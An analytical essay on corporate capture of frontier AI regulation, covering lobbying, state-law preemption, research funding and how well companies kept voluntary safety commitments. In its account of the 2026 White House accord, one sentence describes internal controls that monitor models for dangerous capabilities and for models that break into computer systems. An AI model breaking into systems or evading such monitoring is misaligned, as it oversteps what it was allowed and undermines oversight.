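# Regulating frontier AI developers against corporate capture: antitrust, anti-corruption rules and the limits of self-governance

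## What is corporate capture, and how would we recognise it?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, and their competitors include Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Authority over these companies is scattered. No federal agency in the United States is specifically responsible for frontier AI. Congress debates bills, states such as California write their own laws, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department apply general competition law to AI companies. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block their release.

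All of these bodies hear from the companies constantly, and need to. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence makes regulation serve that industry at the public's expense. Corporate capture is a broader term that also covers influence over research, the press and public debate. People use both terms as accusations at least as often as descriptions, so it matters what an accuser has to prove.

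### From Stigler to a three-part test

The modern idea dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler starts from the state's power to compel, which companies lack. A cash subsidy would attract new rivals to share it, so control over who may enter the industry is usually worth more to existing companies. Voters seldom resist, because a rule that costs each of them a few dollars is not worth the effort of studying, while the industry has enough at stake to fund a campaign. One of his examples is the truck weight limits of the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed 7,000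 pounds of payload for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Later writers argued over how much the word should cover. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes two definitions from *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the theory and evidence by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006). The broad one includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one covers only regulated monopolies that end up manipulating the agencies meant to control them. The broad definition would count nearly all politics as capture, and the narrow one fits an electricity company better than an AI developer.

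Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, drew a line that evidence can settle. On their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen in the writing of a law or in its application. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

- what the public interest requires in this case, stated clearly enough that somebody could argue the statement is wrong;
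- a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wants;
- that the industry intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Each part of the definition is hard to apply. Carpenter and Moss decline to say whether the public interest is what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for or what a welfare economist would calculate. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that the purposes of enacted statutes could serve as the measure. That works for an old agency with a clear mandate, but it works badly for frontier AI in the United States, where there is little federal legislation to measure against. It would also miss a case in which the industry had shaped the statute itself.

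Scholars disagree about whether proving capture requires evidence of intent. Stigler held that we should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects and who gains. The economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation redistributes money, so a search for winners will always find some. The history of radio regulation shows how judging by who gains can mislead. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which suited existing stations, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

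A strict test for capture misses real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false alarms are now the more common mistake. The case they find closest to a full proof is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator, which had not let in a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and the time Stigler wrote. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the industry caused the policy. Evidence of intent tends to be in private emails and meeting notes, so a lack of proof against a company does not show that it is innocent of capture.

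Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when B − K − C is less than η and weak otherwise, where B is a rule's benefits, K is its costs, C is the value that capture destroys, and η is the least net benefit that would justify having the rule. For example, if η is zero and a hypothetical testing rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $40 million, capture could destroy up to $60 million of the rule's value before the public would be better off without it. Strong capture is a reason to repeal or replace a rule, while weak capture is a reason to repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

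### What capture is not

Four neighbours of capture often get the same name.

Bribery is paying an official for an official act. It is a crime even if no rule changes, whereas capture can happen without a crime. If a developer paid a government tester to hide a bad result, it would be guilty of bribery whatever happened to AI regulation afterwards. Moss and Carpenter think such purchases are the exception in the United States. They think unspoken exchanges are far more typical there, through campaign contributions or the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates.

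Lobbying means asking officials for a policy, and most of it is lawful and routine. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House's science and technology office, called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended a ban on its models. A ban would have removed a competitor, but it might also have been good security policy. The letter is evidence of capture only if somebody can show that it changed policy and that the change hurt the public.

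Honest persuasion gives officials evidence that they can check for themselves, as when a developer files test results that outsiders can reproduce. Critics worry that companies instead bury regulators in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is only partly reassuring, because trade associations usually speak for companies, and citation counts don't show what swayed the final decision or what companies told officials in private.

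Market concentration, meaning that few firms share a market, can exist without capture. Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, and that would be true even if no regulator existed. Concentration may make capture easier, though. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more money into a campaign for legislation because fewer of its members can leave the others to pay.

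### Rules that are too weak, and rules that are too heavy

Captured regulation can go wrong in opposite directions. In what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", industry pressure makes a rule or its enforcement weaker than the public interest would recommend. This can happen through federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators issued rulings that freed national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the form that worried Stigler. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had similar fears, mainly of no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others.

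In the entry-barrier form of capture, large firms welcome a costly rule because it takes a larger share of their small rivals' revenue. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenues of $20 billion, and 20 percent for one with revenues of $50 million. If both made a 10 percent profit before the rule, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.99 billion, while the small one's $5 million profit becomes a $5 million loss, which probably drives it out of the market. If two rivals of that size leave and all their customers go to the large company, it gains $100 million in sales and, at the same margin, $10 million in profit, which offsets its audit costs. Any further departures on the same terms would leave it more profitable than before the rule.

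This example depends on the cost being fixed. The small company would pay $25,000 if the charge were 0.05 percent of revenue, and nothing if companies with revenue under, say, $500 million were exempt. But exemptions can become less effective over time. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

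Some rules do burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on the economist Sam Peltzman's work, gives two American examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the expense of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman argues that such rules may still do good on balance. The uneven burden is a drawback to weigh, but it does not show why a rule was written. Rules can also favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, which Stigler attributed to the political influence of small firms.

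One law can show signs of both forms. California rushed through its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a property developer. In Dickinson's account, industry groups softened the bill's requirements and won favourable definitions rather than trying to defeat it, and the remaining compliance costs fell hardest on small firms. Dickinson opposes technology-specific statutes in general, so this account suits his argument, but he grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, which would make it weak capture at most by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

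### Why AI looks exposed

Dickinson gives three reasons to expect corporate capture to be a problem in AI. First, the companies know more than regulators about the technology and how people use it once it is on sale. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. Second, the technology changes quickly, so regulators' knowledge becomes outdated. Third, a few large firms have a lot at stake in each rule, while each member of the public has little.

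These are reasons for vigilance, but they don't establish capture, because an agency can rely on industry for information without being captured. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, modelled complex policy areas and found that decisions can seem to favour industry even when the regulator is pursuing the public interest, since the alternatives may be to ban the activity or leave it alone. Ball argues that the small number of firms building frontier systems also has an advantage, because the law can keep track of them without a huge expansion of the state. Carpenter and Moss add that firms find it easier to unite behind lighter rules, which benefit all of them, than behind barriers that help some and hurt others. If they are right, capture is more likely to produce weak rules when AI companies lobby together, and entry barriers are more of a worry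 when a leading company lobbies alone.

### What a company's position tells us

A developer can be accused of wanting weak rules if it opposes a safety rule, and of wanting to shut out rivals if it supports one. A theory that treats both positions as proof of capture can't be proved wrong, so it explains nothing. A developer might support a rule because the rule is good, because it hurts competitors, or because it heads off something stricter, and might oppose one out of greed or because it is badly drafted.

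Once large firms had complied with American limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or broad public support would have produced the same silence.

Better evidence comes from the details of what a company did. Suppose a draft law requires the $10 million audit but exempts small developers, whose models pose little danger. A large developer asks legislators to delete the exemption, and an internal memo shows that it wants to put pressure on competitors. The next draft drops the exemption, though no other group asked for this. There is then some evidence for all three parts of the test. The case would be much weaker without the memo, and it would nearly collapse if independent safety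 researchers had wanted the same deletion.

### Four remedies

Under self-governance, a company restrains itself through rules it writes and can change, such as a safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Disclosure rules require companies to reveal information they might prefer to keep private, from test results to lobbying, which can provide some of the evidence needed to show capture. Anti-corruption law restricts the money, gifts and job offers that pass between companies and officials. Antitrust, the American name for competition law, limits how companies gain and use market power and what rivals may agree among themselves. The design of the regulator also matters, including where its experts come from and who else gets a hearing. These remedies can conflict. Ball warns that developers who share safety information directly with one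 another risk breaking antitrust law.

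## How do AI companies influence the rules made for them?

Companies make many of their requests to officials in private, so an early study of this influence relied on interviewing people who had observed it. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, among others. They approached nobody who worked for a company that builds general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

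Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10, and information management, meaning selective disclosure, in 9. Influence through social or intellectual status and influence over the media each came up in 7. These counts show which channels informed people were worried about, but they don't measure how much effect any channel had. The sample was also small and not random. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

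### Setting the agenda

Setting the agenda means influencing which problems officials take up and which solutions they consider. Companies can do this by acting before governments do. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in 2023, and to the voluntary commitments that several companies made to the White House that year. One interviewee thought that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Companies can also draw attention to some uses of AI and away from others. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generating text and images leaves police and military uses unexamined.

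The Senate's early hearings on AI show how much room the industry had to influence the rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses testified for a total of 15 hours, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that the stories told at the hearings made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. But senators choose their witnesses, so the witness list is better evidence of whom senators trusted than of anything the companies did.

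### Advocacy

AI companies advocate for their positions through private meetings, dinners, panels and formal letters. Industry employed 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their European interviewees said that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations can also present a position that a few large members favour as the consensus of an industry.

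Nvidia designs the chips that many developers train their models on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell more chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Huang got the decision he lobbied for, but these events don't show whether it was capture. That depends on whether the sales would have hurt the public, which is a dispute about security and trade.

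### Information and staff

Officials need information that companies hold, and companies decide how much of it to release. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about its earlier models, while other developers were still publishing such details.

On the opposite worry, that companies swamp officials with technical material, the study of public comments by Tran and colleagues has more to offer than its overall finding that businesses cite relatively few sources. They started from 13,698 comments to ten agencies, removed those shorter than two pages and the copies sent by mass campaigns, and used language models to pull the sources out of the rest. At equal length, commenters differed widely in the kinds of source they cited:

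- Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.
- Government bodies cited official documents at more than three times the rate of businesses.
- Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, but cited research no more often.
- Civil society groups cited every kind of source at two to three and a half times the rate of businesses.

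Businesses cited 83 percent fewer research articles than web pages. They were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, produced 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses.

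Public comments may also matter less than they seem to. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that can meet with regulators has little reason to put its best evidence in a public comment.

People also move between government and AI companies. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser and shareholder at the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The extra seat gave Microsoft more access, but that falls short of changing policy.

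Companies have also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be a sign of capture, or the offices may have learned which rules would not work.

The most contested appointment is that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive investments in AI. After 130 days in the post he became co-chair of the president's science council. Its members include Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Bitcoinist's *Trump's Crypto And AI Czar David Sacks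 Bows Out After 130 Days*.

By May 2026, a White House team had spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, according to people quoted in Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks. Trump then signed an order creating a voluntary framework, under which companies may share certain advanced models with the government before release.

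If Mint's account is right, we know who caused the change, which is rare, but the motive is less clear. Sacks told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that a regulator modelled on the one that approves medicines could lose the United States its lead of only six to nine months. He is an investor, but he may sincerely believe this, and Mint's account does not show that any company asked him to make the call.

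### Funding research

Companies fund academic laboratories, endow professorships and sponsor conferences. They also own the computing power that academics need to study large models, which gives researchers a reason to choose projects that suit the companies. One interviewee recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and said a large share had.

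Companies can influence academic debate without buying conclusions. A former congressional staffer observed that they can fund academics who already agree with them, which costs less than persuading others. Every resulting paper may be honest, but the companies' side of an argument will still have more professors. Checking individual studies for bias would miss this, because the bias is in which academics get funded.

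### Framing public debate

Companies also address the public, partly to reach policymakers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about good uses of AI, though they could not say how well such campaigns work. Some also thought much of the press is hostile to technology companies.

The commonest frames appear in the most ambitious attempt so far to count the signs of capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

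- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions;
- conflicting involvement, such as the revolving door and officials' stakes in companies;
- market influence, such as industry consortia that set standards without other interested parties;
- elusion of law, such as ignoring existing laws, misreading them or retaliating against whistleblowers;
- epistemic and discourse influence, which runs from research sponsorship to hype and "ethics washing".

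A search of 100 news articles for these mechanisms found 249 instances. The two most common categories were "discourse and epistemic influence" and "elusion of law". Elusion of law mostly involved companies that disregarded antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law or interpreted it in contentious ways. Justifications appeared in 49 of the articles. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest came next, and then competitiveness, in 12.

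The count of 249 depends heavily on the choice of articles. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection on capture that researchers had compiled and shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent.

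The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read and labeled each of the 100 articles. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen identical labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

The categories are also broad. An official who repeats a company's argument counts as an instance even if the argument is correct. So does a company that breaches copyright law, although this doesn't require a captured regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure the extent of capture or show what causes it. Their list can help investigators decide where to look, but its totals describe what journalists report.

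### The European code of practice

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for regulatory capture requires more than that. It can be applied to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, taking comments on successive drafts from companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published the final text in July 2025.

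Birhane and colleagues accuse the experts of weakening the code at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. They rely on a 2025 article by L. Cabrera, L. Caroli and D. E. Harris, who urge readers in its title not to undermine the Act with a "faulty" code.

The first part, a clear statement of the public interest, is easier to establish here because the AI Act's stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. If the critics describe the drafts correctly, making human-rights protections optional was a move away from that purpose.

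The evidence doesn't yet show that the changes brought the code closer to what industry wanted, or that companies caused them. The first claim would require comparing the changes with what companies asked for at each draft. The second would also require ruling out other explanations. For example, the experts might have decided by themselves that a code for model developers was the wrong place for some of these protections. The companies' participation in the drafting proves little, since their opponents took part as well.

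The evidence of intent is better for the AI Act itself. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to write in a wide exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. These accounts make the accusation about the code more plausible but do not prove it.

### The push to override state laws

The American fight over federal preemption is much better documented. In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Google asked for federal policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry. Companies that worked with the federal AI Safety Institute would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier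 models, Silicon UK reported in *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removing it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, said the moratorium could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

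Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous of these laws and to deny some broadband money to the states that had them. Officials were to consult Sacks at almost every step. The order also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchases of AI.

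The White House sent Congress its AI framework on 20 March 2026. Under it, states could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026).

The administration also went to court on a developer's side. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a lighter law based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a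 privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In August, the department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

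Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would also have overridden some state laws. After the text leaked, the company promised to reword that part.

Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline with what she calls floor preemption, in which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law.

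### Was that capture?

The hardest part of the test is the public interest, because the argument for one national rule is serious. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules weigh most on small businesses and may drive some services out of some states. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

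Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argues that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of EPIC would accept a national law if it matched the strongest state protections.

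The Senate rejected a ban on state rules that would have put little in their place, so its vote doesn't show that preemption itself is against the public interest. Blackburn said that states should keep their powers until Congress passed its own protections. One can therefore defend only the narrower claim that removing state safeguards without replacing them harms the public. That claim fits the moratorium and much of the executive order, but not the June draft, or at least not well.

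Policy moved towards what the companies had requested. Within a year of the letters from OpenAI and Google, the White House officially supported overriding state laws on frontier AI. The effect on state law was smaller. Colorado weakened its act, but Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though Schruers's association had asked him to veto it.

The companies' intent to influence the rules is on record, since they made their requests in writing and xAI went to court. It is harder to establish whether they changed the outcome. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January 2025, before the companies made their requests, and might have targeted state laws without their encouragement. In Colorado, the timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but it does not establish why legislators rewrote the act.

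This is a much stronger case of capture than the other episode. It is a documented attempt at what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, with one visible success at state level and repeated failure in Congress. The case would be complete with evidence that the administration took its policy from the companies. The obvious places to look for that evidence are the Commerce Department's drafts and Sacks's correspondence.

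### Other readings of the same behaviour

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that talk of safety is itself a way to avoid oversight. As Tran and colleagues summarise the argument, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits this well, because it would have given companies relief from binding state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with a federal safety body. The argument fits less well when a company supports duties that others can enforce. Even where it does fit, the safety work need not be fake, since a company can run useful tests and also cite them as a reason not to pass a law.

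In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and calls for AI regulation grew. David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" and portrayed the alarm as a ploy that serves the major players (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). His argument follows the entry-barrier theory of capture, which holds that large companies support regulation because it keeps smaller competitors out.

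Only three of the 17 interviews in Wei and colleagues' study touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. An economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer took the idea more seriously, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that rivals have to spend the same. Requirements for audits and safety plans could have this effect, although the June draft would have exempted developers below its revenue threshold.

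An AI company that asks for voluntary standards and no state laws fits Yew and Judge's interpretation, while one that asks for costly duties on all developers, including small ones, fits Sacks's.

The most charitable explanation for companies' influence is that they know things nobody else does. Wei and colleagues accept much of this explanation and call industry participation essential. One of their interviewees recalled a hearing where former senior officials, sent to testify by a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information about cybercrime with points that suited the exchange.

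Tran and colleagues found that businesses brought less cited research than universities did, but this is weaker evidence against this reading than it looks, because developers' private knowledge, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, is seldom in a form that anyone can cite. Companies create part of this advantage themselves, as the thin disclosures about GPT-4 show. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise inside government and requiring companies to report more, so that officials can check what the industry tells them.

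## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. AI companies have made three large sets of them since 2023, and at the US federal level these promises have largely taken the place of binding rules on frontier AI. It is hard to tell whether the companies kept them, because much of the wording is vague, few of the promises had a deadline, and the White House assigned nobody to check.

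### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
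- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about AI.

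The companies set no dates for these commitments, but said they would keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, that version promised nothing about the models of a company that never surpassed GPT-4. The September version instead compared each company's new models with its own best one.

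The second set of commitments came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the number later rose to 20. Each agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

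The newest set of voluntary commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

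The accord has four layers. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models in training and in use, looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into computer systems. An internal team should make sure the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

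The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and names no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or require audits to be published. Nothing in it stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

The accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors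 to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the deadline, receive no report for two years and still have kept its commitment.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. Phrases like "protecting children" don't specify when a company has done enough, so they split the text of the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and wrote scoring criteria for each. They gave each of the 16 companies a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

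For example, the researchers split the promise to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff whose jobs require it. Anthropic scored two out of three. It earned the first point by describing measures such as two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone, and the second because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mentions an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that they restrict access to the weights. The missed point means only that the researchers found no published statement of such a restriction, not that any Anthropic employee can copy the weights.

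Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in their published abstract. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent.

Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. Because there are only three indicators, one company can change the average substantially. In another set of results, Palantir gets all three points instead of none, which alone raises the average to 23 percent. Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about their defences, since a detailed account would help attackers. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. But at least one company earned each of the three points, so some disclosure must be possible.

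Elsewhere the scoring was generous. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92 percent, largely because companies that make no such models got full marks by default. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and excluding those four indicators would give it 20 points out of 26, or 77 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

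Some companies judged themselves even more generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covers its AI systems.

The 52 percent is best read as the share of indicators for which researchers found published evidence that a company had done something consistent with its promise. The companies may have done much more in private, and a stricter reader might have accepted less of this evidence.

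### Grading the safety frameworks

Nobody can check whether a company follows the framework it published after Seoul unless that framework commits the company to something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, compared 12 frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge.

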